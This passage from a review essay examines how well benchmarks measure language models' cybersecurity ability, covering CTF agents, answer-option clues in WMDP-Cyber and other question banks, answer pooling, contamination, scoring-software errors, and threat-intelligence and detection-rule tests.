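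GPT-4-Turbo scored 85.87 per cent with answer options and 51.90 per cent without them. It solved either 39 or 73 per cent of challenges, depending on the scaffold, so its solve rate can be lower or higher than its score without options. The challenges also differ from the ones the questions were based on, so it isn't clear that 39 per cent represents a further fall. On a harder set of 200 challenges from the CSAW competition, the improved agent solved 18.

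### What the model was missing

The improved agent, CTFAgent, gives the model better tools and a way to search the knowledge points that Ji and colleagues had extracted for their questions. When the agent reads a program, the search finds similar vulnerable code and returns the matching knowledge. When the agent proposes an attack, the search looks for a similar one that worked. The better tools let the agent exchange text with a remote server line by line, use a stronger decompiler (a program that turns machine code into readable code) and get short hints when it is about to misuse a tool.

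The researchers also ran the agent with each addition removed. A run counts as having a valid approach if the agent solved the challenge or identified the right weakness. The figures are out of 100 challenges.

| Setup | Valid approach | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode scaffold | 48 | 39 |
| Better tools, no retrieval | 76 | 59 |
| Retrieval, basic tools | 69 | 61 |
| Better tools and retrieval | 82 | 73 |

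With better tools and no retrieval, the agent had to rely on the model's own knowledge of attacks, yet it found a valid approach in 28 more challenges than before. In these cases the model probably knew enough to recognise the weakness but couldn't examine it well enough with the earlier tools. Poor tools can therefore partly explain a low task score, even when the model seems to have misunderstood the challenge.

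Retrieval helped about as much as the better tools did, raising the number of solved challenges from 59 to 73 when the agent already had those tools. This fits the drop in scores on the open questions, because the search gives the model something to recognise. The gain could be inflated if the write-ups used to build the database covered some of the test challenges, and Ji and colleagues do not describe removing any that did.

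In logs from earlier InterCode runs with the original setup, the model often wrote a sensible script that needed a missing Python library, and then failed to install it. In a challenge about RSA, a common encryption scheme, it correctly set out to split a large number into its prime factors, but ran out of time because it tried to compute them itself instead of checking an online database of known factors. Even with the better tools, most failures on InterCode came when the agent used up its 30 rounds of interaction. Sometimes, after its first idea failed, it named the next weakness to try, but then wrote about the importance of CTF competitions instead of trying it.

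The agent also attempted picoCTF 2024, where it solved 19 of 46 challenges (41 per cent) and placed in the top 23.6 per cent of nearly 7,000 teams. Comparing a solve rate like this with an exam score can be misleading. 41 per cent looks poor next to 86 per cent on single-choice questions, but three quarters of the human teams did worse, although many of them were probably beginners or gave up early.

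### Small models with better answer options

CTFKnow's wrong options were obvious, and harder ones might narrow the gap. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) uses 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 240 open ones written from the same source material, including attack catalogues, hacking tutorials and tool manuals. The instructions for writing the questions called for wrong options that were realistic and close to the right one. A model judged whether each open answer was factually correct and rated its quality from 0 to 10.

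The gap remained. The researchers' own RedSage models and Qwen3-8B did best on the open questions. The other small models, including Cisco's Foundation-Sec, scored 71 to 80 per cent with options and 40 to 51 per cent without. The GPT-4 models' scores fell by a similar amount, about 30 points, on CTFKnow, so obvious wrong options are unlikely to be the only cause of the fall there.

However, the open questions differ from the multiple-choice questions in content as well as format, and some clearly ask for more. One multiple-choice item asks how one piece of malware hides its files, while an open item asks for all the techniques another uses, and its reference answer lists four. A model that listed only two of them would be marked correct only by a lenient judge.

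Further training moved RedSage's multiple-choice and open-answer scores in opposite directions. The researchers trained a second version to give answers that people prefer, using general data unrelated to security. It scored 84.83 per cent on multiple choice, down from 85.73 for the first version, but its open answers were correct about 7 points more often. That gain is only about 17 of the 240 questions, so some of it may be luck. Still, a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice score would have kept the version whose open answers were less often correct.

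### Harder kinds of work

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models at all six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning into remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The test of remembering used 266 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers paraphrased in case the models had seen the originals in training. The middle levels used course questions and short vulnerable programs. For evaluating, the models wrote threat reports on 26 small web applications, and for creating, they did five projects from a graduate course.

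Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply at the higher levels. The table shows scores for the lowest level and the two highest as percentages of the available points. The question scores are averages over all 266 questions, and the project scores are the combined marks for the five projects.

| Model | Questions with options | Threat reports | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86.1 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
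| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7 | 68.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9 | 67.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |

The two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, fit the conclusion, but GPT-5-mini does not. The researchers also looked for the highest level each model reached before first falling below a chosen threshold. GPT-5-mini passed all six levels even at the strictest threshold. At least for this model and these tasks, the question score did not overstate what the model could do.

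The question scores also rank the models in nearly the same order as the threat reports and the projects do, with a rank correlation of 0.9 in each case. But they understate the differences between the models, whose scores span 10.5 points on the questions, 44 on the threat reports and 33.5 on the projects.

Each level uses different tasks and marking rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Two people marked samples of the course answers and the answers about vulnerable programs. They agreed only moderately, at 0.41 and 0.42 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The threat reports also earn marks for structure. For example, GPT-4o-mini got 28 of 30 points for identifying threats but only 2 of 10 for the overview, which it often left out.

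Siddiq and colleagues limited four of the five models to 4,096 tokens per answer, roughly 3,000 words, but could not set this limit for GPT-5-mini. A threat report has to list assets, describe the architecture and document at least five threats, so part of GPT-5-mini's lead may also come from having more room to write.

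## Getting the right option without the knowledge

Clues in the wording can let a model pick the right option without knowing the answer. This may partly explain why scores fell so far when Ji and colleagues removed the options from their CTF questions. Such clues matter a good deal for WMDP-Cyber, a question bank that researchers use to judge how much dangerous knowledge a model has.

### Twenty-eight questions from WMDP-Cyber

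WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biological, chemical and cyber threats, with 1,987 in the cyber part. Researchers use the score as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and as a test of unlearning, the attempt to delete such knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. If the unlearning works, the score should drop to about 25 per cent, the chance baseline. Questions that contain clues to their answers spoil this test, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still score above chance and appear to have kept it.

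In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) suspected that their model was choosing right answers without having the deleted facts. They had deleted facts from Llama 3.1 8B and then retrained it on different facts of the same kind to see whether the deleted ones came back. Accuracy rose on 21 of 28 questions, although the retraining hadn't covered their answers. Sondej and Yang gave Claude Opus 4.1 the questions and how far accuracy had recovered on each, and asked what text patterns might explain the difference. It suggested that the right answer was often the most detailed and specific option.

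Sondej and Yang then checked the length of the options. The right answer was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy had risen (52 per cent) and in 1 of the other 7 (14 per cent). If length had nothing to do with the recovery, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eleven. They also tested the pattern on the same questions in which they found it, which makes the evidence weaker.

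The 28 questions are only 1.4 per cent of WMDP-Cyber and aren't a random sample. Sondej and Yang kept only questions whose right answer was shorter than 60 characters, and dropped those with "all of the above" as the answer. Length may therefore be a better clue in the full benchmark than in their sample, but they did not measure it there.

One of their examples has a different weakness. It asks what the *-max_len* flag does in LibFuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software to make it crash. The right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input, and no other option mentions length. A candidate who can guess that "len" means "length" therefore doesn't need to know LibFuzzer. The right answer isn't the longest option, and the clue helps only someone who can see the question.

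Length is a common giveaway in other question banks too, perhaps because a writer needs more words to make an option exactly right than to make it wrong. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is right in 42 per cent of the questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the figure fell from over 55 per cent to 43.2 per cent after the developers lengthened 136 wrong options. *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in a security test. People checking the questions about company logs and policies found some right options noticeably longer than the wrong ones, but the paper doesn't give the number.

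### Taking the question away

An options-only test gives a model the answer options without the question. If the model picks the correct option more often than chance, the options must contain some information about the answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all picked the right option for 405 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 items (31.8 per cent) without seeing the question. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20 items. Even if they always picked the same option as each other, they would all be right on only 25 per cent by luck. The researchers removed the 405 items to make a more robust version of the benchmark.

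Other researchers have taken such results as a reason to distrust the whole format. Chandak and colleagues (2025) argue that models should write their own answers, which another model then compares to a reference answer. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) object that success on an options-only test doesn't always mean that a question is faulty. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the soda can merely because it is the only drink. But it may also work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer it correctly, using the knowledge it was meant to test.

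To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models pick the right option and their guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this criterion reduced the share of suspect items from 83 to 6 per cent. The 6 per cent is approximate because a language model judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judges on about 82 per cent of a validation sample.

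*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the reasoning models write before answering. Some of this reasoning relies on shallow cues, but the models also recall facts about the options and rule out the false ones. For example, a model can reject "spiders eat grass" without seeing the question because it knows something about spiders.

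How well a model can answer from the options alone depends heavily on their format. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes options-only tests on law exams. Two models scored no better than chance on 1,655 questions from Swiss universities, where every option only refers to statements listed in the question, such as "i and iii". The same models did well on another bank, where each option was a complete legal statement. The WMDP-Cyber options quoted by Sondej and Yang are also complete statements, so they could give away answers in the same way.

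A high score on an options-only test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it relies on the clues when it can see the question. The test can also miss clues. It could easily miss the one in the LibFuzzer item, which is the match between the flag's name in the question and the right option, so a low score doesn't show that a question bank is free of clues.

### Pooling the answers

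Ruling out weak options is another way to score without knowing the answer. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, published a method in September 2026 for measuring how much this helps. They call it answer pooling, and it needs no new questions:

1. Take several questions about the same passage or topic, for example five questions with four options each.
2. Put all 20 options into one shuffled list.
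3. Have the model assign one option to each question, using no option twice.
4. Compare its accuracy with its ordinary multiple-choice score on the same questions.

If one question's answer is Wireshark and another's is Autopsy, each tool becomes a plausible wrong option for the other question. Pooling the options of five questions into one list of 20 also cuts the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000, to 15!/20!, about 1 in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the longer list, so Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit".

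They also delete the right answer from some questions and tell the model that it may reply "none". The false-answer rate is the share of these unanswerable questions on which the model picks an option anyway. The table shows results, in percentages, for seven of the 11 models they tested on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. For the last two columns, the researchers delete the right answer from two of every five questions. The last column comes from ordinary multiple-choice questions with "none of these" printed as an option.

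| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | False answers, pooled | False answers, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 99.3 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 87.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 97.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 94.5 | 38.0 |

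Pooling lowered the strongest model's score by 3 points and the weakest model's by 24, which widened the gap between them from 25 points to 46. It also put gpt-oss-120b below Gemma 3 12B. FormationEval argues that leftover clues in its options help all models equally and so don't affect comparisons. Eltahir and colleagues studied elimination, not clues such as length, but their results make that argument hard to rely on.

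The longer list doesn't seem to cause the drop by itself. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages, every text model scored at least as well as it did on ordinary multiple choice.

Still, the term "elimination credit" slightly overstates what pooling measures. Among a question's own four options, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right almost as often after pooling (90.2 per cent) as before (91.6 per cent). It lost points mainly by choosing options that belonged to other questions. It could tell the right answer from three other options but sometimes not from nineteen, which may just mean that the pooled question is harder. Some pooled questions may also have two good answers, a problem that an automatic check flagged in 7.5 per cent of the QuALITY questions. All models also answered with little or no prior reasoning, so the drops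 could be smaller in normal use.

The false-answer rates are more worrying for security work. An analyst who asks a model which of three explanations fits an alert needs it to reject all three if they are wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that still had an answer, at 75.0 and 75.3 per cent, but gave false answers to 28 and 70 per cent of those without one. A score on ordinary questions would not reveal this difference, because every question has a right option. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers, but it also declined 20 per cent of the questions that had an answer.

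None of the eight benchmarks that Eltahir and colleagues converted is about security. The method should still work on security questions, because it doesn't need questions that share a passage or video. Five of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, have neither, and the researchers grouped their questions by subject instead.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model can also memorize the right options without understanding the subject. Question banks circulate on the internet, and some may end up in its training data.

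*Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, by Keppler, Kunz and colleagues, looks for signs that models from mid-2024 had trained on test questions. It compares their scores on MMLU Computer Security, which is widely available online, with their scores on 200 questions from two Cisco exams. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 models did about equally well on both. Qwen2, Mistral Large 2 and especially the small Phi-3 models did clearly worse on the Cisco questions, which could mean that they had trained on MMLU.

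The evidence is indirect, and the researchers stress that they don't want to accuse any company. The Cisco exams cover different material and sometimes require several right options, so weaker models could score lower on them than on MMLU even without having trained on MMLU. Equal scores don't rule out training on the test questions either, because Keppler and colleagues took the Cisco questions from a public exam-preparation website, and a model could have trained on both sets.

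Balepur and colleagues searched the web for a sample of questions from all subjects in MMLU, including computer security, and found 45 per cent of them online. Ten models averaged 85 per cent on those questions and 75 per cent on the rest. If memorisation caused the whole difference, leaks would add about 4.5 points to the overall score. The real effect could be smaller, because easy questions may be more likely to end up on flashcard sites. On TruthfulQA, the models did slightly worse on the questions that were online.

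### Right answers that the software cannot read

Question scores can also be too low. In most tests, a program searches the model's reply for a letter and marks the answer wrong if it finds none. Gaddi and colleagues told four small models to reply with a single letter to 250 questions. Three scored between 75 and 78 per cent, but Ministral-3-8B scored only 40.8. It often wrote a justification first, and the program then failed to find its letter even when the reasoning was correct. For this to explain the whole gap from 75 per cent, the program would have had to miss almost half of Ministral's right answers. Gaddi and colleagues don't report how many it missed, so Ministral may also be worse at the task.

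Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security benchmarks with ten models and found much larger errors. The software for RedSage's questions stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so the software had no answer to mark. Letting the model finish and ignoring its reasoning when looking for the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

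Most errors of this kind are small. Changing the rule for finding the answer affected eight of the ten models, by up to 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. A score near zero for a good model is easy to spot, whereas a loss of 10 or 15 points can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. GPT-5's oddly low SecEval score in CAIBench could be an example. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the models with the same settings where possible, nine of the ten moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. If a buyer compares scores published by different teams, the differences may therefore come from the teams' software as much as from the models.

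Wrong answer keys also lower scores. Berriche and colleagues had an automatic checker look up 998 questions, chosen because most models' answers differed from the key, and it confirmed 238 errors. Those errors make up 0.5 per cent of the 48,662 questions in the audit. The true share is probably higher, since this method misses wrong keys that match most models' answers.

### How many points are at stake

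Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on a security exam with four options per question. The correction for guessing, (0.85 − *g*) / (1 − *g*), gives the share of questions it answers without guessing, where *g* is the fraction of its guesses that are right.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | *g* | Share it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 80% |
| Picks the longest option, if that is right as often as in WMDP-Bio | 42% | 74% |
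| Rules out two options and guesses between the others | 50% | 70% |

Answer pooling gives a similar estimate. On QuALITY, the four models that scored between 80 and 88 per cent lost 9 to 14 points. These estimates partly measure the same thing, so adding them together would count some of the same effect twice. Leaked questions could inflate the score by a few more points, while faulty keys and unreadable answers lower it.

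Clues and elimination might explain 10 to 15 points of a mid-strength model's score on a typical multiple-choice security test, and perhaps only 3 or 4 points for the strongest models. That is too little to explain the fifty-point gap between Gemma 3 12B's scores on CyberMetric and on naming weaknesses. To score 85 per cent, a model that knew only half the answers would have to get 70 per cent of the other questions right, and picking the longest option succeeds far less often than that. Most of the difference between the two kinds of test must come from the tasks they set.

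These estimates come from biology questions and reading tests because there seem to be none for security exams. None of the studies described here ran an options-only test on WMDP-Cyber, CyberMetric, SecEval or SecBench, or made a pooled version of any security exam. The only direct measurement for WMDP-Cyber is the length of the options in Sondej and Yang's 28 questions. An options-only test would be easy to run, since it needs only the existing questions with the first line deleted.

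## Threat intelligence and malware analysis from real evidence

Security analysts seldom work from memory. They read evidence, such as a report on a hacking group or a log of what a suspicious program did, and turn it into something their colleagues can use. Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information on attackers, their methods and their targets, usually drawn from reports. It is a good field for comparing what models know with what they can do, because researchers have moved from quiz questions to tests based on full reports, malware logs and detection rules that have to work.

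### A quiz and four analyst tasks

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tested the same five models on a quiz and four analyst tasks. GPT-4o wrote most of the 2,500 quiz questions, and people corrected or removed the faulty ones. The main sources for the questions were MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attacker behaviour into tactics (aims) and techniques (means), and a catalogue of over 900 kinds of software weakness.

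In the tasks, the model names the weakness behind a vulnerability, rates its severity, lists the ATT&CK techniques in a description of malware, and uses a report with the names removed to identify the group behind an attack. The lists of techniques get an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of correct items the model listed) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The severity column shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 10, so lower is better. The quiz, weakness and attacker columns show percentages.

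| Model | Quiz | Weaknesses | Severity error | Techniques (F1) | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.0 | 72.0 | 1.31 | 0.64 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.7 | 65.9 | 1.83 | 0.47 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3 | 44.7 | 1.91 | 0.16 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.1 | 67.2 | 1.57 | 0.31 | 44 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo came last in the multiple-choice quiz, 7 points behind the small Llama 3 8B, but beat it in all four practical tasks. It scored 22 points higher at naming weaknesses. Chance can't explain these gaps, because the quiz had 2,500 questions and the weakness task covered 1,000 vulnerabilities. A buyer choosing between the two models by quiz score would have picked the one that did worse on the tasks.

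The rank correlation between quiz scores and task scores is 0.3 for weaknesses, 0.3 for severity and 0.9 for techniques. Five models are too few to draw firm conclusions, but it would make sense for the quiz to predict the technique task best, because most of the quiz's questions come from ATT&CK.

However, the quiz scores don't overstate the models' level. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well at naming weaknesses, which have hundreds of possible labels, as it did on the four-option quiz. After correcting for guessing, its quiz score falls to 61 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's falls to 39 per cent, far below the 67 per cent it scored at naming weaknesses.

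Part of the reason is that the quiz asks for details nobody needs to memorise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows sample items with all five models' answers. One asks for the ATT&CK number of the technique System Information Discovery and offers T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428. No model picked the correct answer, T1426, which an analyst would look up. All five models also missed a question about which strategy aims to create a list of permitted inputs. According to the key, the answer is to assume that all input is malicious, which is good advice but doesn't obviously answer the question.

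The tasks have similar faults. One vulnerability let a remote user get into a SonicWall management system using an existing SSH key. Two models labelled it as hard-coded credentials, which was a reasonable reading of a very short description. They got no credit because the official label is an insecure default.

Later scores on these tests are hard to compare with the originals. In the 2025 CAIBench study, GPT-5 scored 73 per cent on the quiz, 2 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo in the original tests, and 61 per cent at naming weaknesses, 11 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo. The most likely explanation is a difference in prompts or marking, as with GPT-5's low SecEval score in the same study.

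Memory may also help models with some of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo identified the attacker in 18 of 31 reports from before its training data ended and in 8 of 19 later ones, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. AthenaBench, a successor to CTIBench, leaves less room for memorised answers because it draws its tasks from live sources (*Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, 2026). *CTIConnect* (2025) objects that CTIBench did not let models look anything up, whereas an analyst would be able to consult the weakness catalogue.

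### Full-length reports

Most of the texts in CTIBench are short. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argue that models look good at threat intelligence because researchers test them on sentences and paragraphs. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 complete reports on hacking campaigns. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569.

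The models had to read each report and extract the group's name, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities the group exploited and the attack vector, meaning how it got in. The table shows the range across the three models, in percentages, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 87–89 | 87–89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77 | 72–77 |
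| Exploited vulnerabilities | 67–72 | 87–90 |
| Attack vector | 53–68 | 74–83 |

The models found about nine in ten of the exploited vulnerabilities, but roughly three in ten of those they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues explain that a report on one campaign often mentions other groups and earlier attacks, which a model can confuse with that campaign.

The evidence that length causes the errors is weaker. Mezzi and colleagues compare their precision of 0.76 with values of 0.83 to 0.89 from earlier papers, which used different texts and asked for different things. They show one example in which a model does well on a paragraph and worse on the whole report. Systematically testing the same models on both excerpts and full reports would have been more convincing.

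*From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) cites a June 2026 test in which open models reached an F1 of only 0.22 at labelling the ATT&CK techniques in reports. This doesn't establish whether reports are harder to label than short descriptions either, because the two open models in CTIBench scored 0.16 and 0.47 on short descriptions.

Mezzi and colleagues also asked the models about hacking groups without supplying a report. The models recalled at most 17 per cent of the vulnerabilities that a group had exploited, compared with 87 to 90 per cent when they could read about a campaign. A question test without documents would therefore have greatly understated how useful these models were. Two models identified the type of group correctly 2 per cent of the time, which is too low to take literally because random picks among the three types (criminal, nation-state actor and spy) would be right about a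 third of the time. A government's spying group fits two of these labels, so the models probably applied them differently from the answer key.

Worked examples and further training had mixed effects. Training on similar reports raised Gemini's F1 score for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered GPT-4o's F1 score for campaigns from 0.72 to 0.58.

### Asking twice, and how sure the model is

An analyst who asks a model the same question twice could get two different vulnerabilities to patch. To test for this, Mezzi and colleagues ran every prompt ten times with the models' randomness set as low as possible and calculated an interval for the average score. The intervals were at most 2 points wide for extraction and 6 points wide for answers from memory.

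They conclude that the models are inconsistent, but the variations are small, and the measure doesn't capture the danger they describe. If a model replaces one correct vulnerability in its list with another, its score stays the same but the analyst's to-do list changes. Counting how many answers change from run to run would be more informative. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which tests newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 on malware reports, guards against this problem by running each input three times and keeping only the items that appear at least twice.

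Mezzi and colleagues also measured whether GPT-4o's confidence matches its accuracy. They took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It is 0 when the two match in every group, so that answers with 90 per cent confidence, for example, are right 90 per cent of the time.

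GPT-4o's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Further training raised the error for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48. Mezzi and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, although the measure doesn't record the direction of the gap. With a gap of 28 points, a team can't safely accept every answer above some confidence level and have people check only the rest. An ordinary question score doesn't measure this gap, because it counts confident and hesitant wrong answers the same.

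### Multiple choice with a malware log

A multiple-choice test can still make the model read real evidence. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses records of malware run in a sandbox, an isolated Windows machine that records what a program does. The model answers questions about these records, which list processes, extracted files, network traffic and more. The test has 609 such questions and another 588 about 45 threat reports. Meta's Llama models wrote most of the questions, and security experts checked every one.

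Questions in the benchmark can have several right options, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the full set exactly. Models answered 15 to 28 per cent of the malware questions correctly and 43 to 53 per cent of those about threat reports. Most models scored above 90 per cent on CyberMetric80. Multiple-choice tests can evidently be hard, and a lot depends on what the model has to read before choosing.

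How the evidence is presented seems to matter more than how much of it there is. The models scored 5 to 10 points higher when they were given the extracted text of each threat report instead of images of its pages. Many of the malware records come close to 128,000 tokens, the limit for several of the models, but the models did about as well when Deason and colleagues cut the records down to the most important fields.

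Text alone can also leave out evidence. One question depends on a screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes. Deason and colleagues tested six models on it. All six answered correctly from the page images, but only one did from the text, and three did when given both.

The scores are far above chance. Deason and colleagues calculate chance for a guesser who randomly picks how many of nine options to tick, then which ones. On a question with *K* right options, the chance of an exact match is 1/9 × 1/C(9, *K*), where C(9, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* options from nine. With one right option, the chance is 1 in 81. The average is 0.63 per cent over all the malware questions and 1.7 per cent for the threat-report questions, which have six options. Always ticking one option at random on the malware questions would score higher, at 4.3 per cent, because 39 per cent of them have a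 single right answer.

### Fair judgement, low score

A model can judge individual options fairly well and still get a low exact-match score. If it judges each of *n* options correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows the resulting scores as percentages.

| Options judged correctly | Score with six options | Score with nine | Score with ten |
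|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26 | 13 | 11 |
| 85 | 38 | 23 | 20 |
| 90 | 53 | 39 | 35 |
| 95 | 74 | 63 | 60 |

The threat-report questions have up to six options. For the malware questions, Deason and colleagues give a maximum of ten in one place and use nine in a calculation elsewhere, though their instructions for writing the questions asked for around six. With nine options, the malware scores of 15 to 28 per cent correspond to judging 81 to 87 per cent of the options correctly. With six, the threat-report scores of 43 to 53 per cent correspond to 87 to 90 per cent. The gap of about 25 points between the two tests could therefore come from a fairly small difference in judgement combined with a different number of options.

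But 81 to 87 per cent is less impressive than it looks. On average, only 2.4 of the nine options in a malware question are right, so a model that ticked nothing would judge 74 per cent of the options correctly and still score zero. For the threat reports, ticking nothing would get 68 per cent of the options right, so 87 to 90 per cent is a clearer success. The models probably judged fewer options correctly than these figures suggest, because the figures assume that errors are independent, and misreading one line of a log can lead to several wrong judgements.

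Partial credit avoids some of these problems. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options the model ticked by the number of options that are either ticked or correct. If the answer is A and C and the model ticks A, C and D, it gets 2/3, whereas exact-match scoring gives it zero. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 53.6 per cent on the threat-report questions with exact-match scoring and 73.2 per cent with Jaccard. The small Qwen3-4B rose only from 6.0 to 10.1 per cent.

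The fairer rule depends on the job. If a model lists the machines an attacker has reached and misses one, the attacker may stay in the network, but a summary for the next shift can contain one doubtful remark and still be useful.

The models in CyberSOCEval predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, but newer models show a similar gap between partial and full success. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.5 per cent on the harder malware investigations when given partial credit, but fully solved only one of six.

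*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests models on reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. In the malware tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 87.4 per cent of the objectives and passed 76.3 per cent of the tasks. Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain how the malware cleanup would be graded raised these figures to 92.9 and 82.1 per cent, so some of the model's failures were apparently misunderstandings about the grading. The same sentence raised the pass rate of Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, only from 53.3 to 53.9 per cent. These tasks are too different from CyberSOCEval to predict Opus 5.5's score there, but CyberSOCEval's range of 15 to 28 per cent is probably a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 analyse malware.

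### From a report to a working detection rule

Multiple-choice questions don't require the model to produce anything, even when they are about real evidence. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models sort incoming articles by relevance, follow up sources and draft a threat report. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites *CyberThreat-Eval*'s results as evidence that scores on structured threat intelligence tests don't predict performance on such open-ended work. An analyst has to spend time judging a drafted report, but a detection rule, which searches logs for signs of an attack and raises an alert, is easier to check because a program can run it.

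Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *CTI-REALM*, at Microsoft. They based attacks on 37 public reports and reference rules, and carried them out on Linux machines, in Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. They saved one to three days of logs, which also contain ordinary activity. In each of 50 tasks, an agent gets a description of the behaviour to detect and has up to 70 messages to find the relevant report, identify the ATT&CK techniques, choose among 12 log sources, test its queries and submit a rule in two formats.

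The quality of the rule makes up 65 per cent of the total score. It combines the F1 of the log entries that the rule's query returns with a mark from GPT-5-Mini, which is also one of the models under test. The other 35 per cent comes from intermediate steps: 12.5 for the report, 7.5 for the techniques, 10 for the log sources and 5 for running at least two successful queries.

The table shows eight of the 16 configurations. All figures are percentages of the maximum. "Medium" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model is allowed to do.

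| Model | Total | Rule quality | Techniques | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 57 | 50 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 52 | 56 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 | 48 | 54 | 88 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 57 | 52 | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 54 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 51 | 41 | 62 | 42 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45 | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote equally good rules, and Opus 4.5 has a higher total only because it earned more points for intermediate steps. GPT-5 on low effort also matched Opus 4.5's rule quality, though it ran two successful queries in only 22 per cent of the tasks, against 92 per cent for Opus 4.5. For a team that only wants good rules, the second column is therefore the relevant score, rather than the total.

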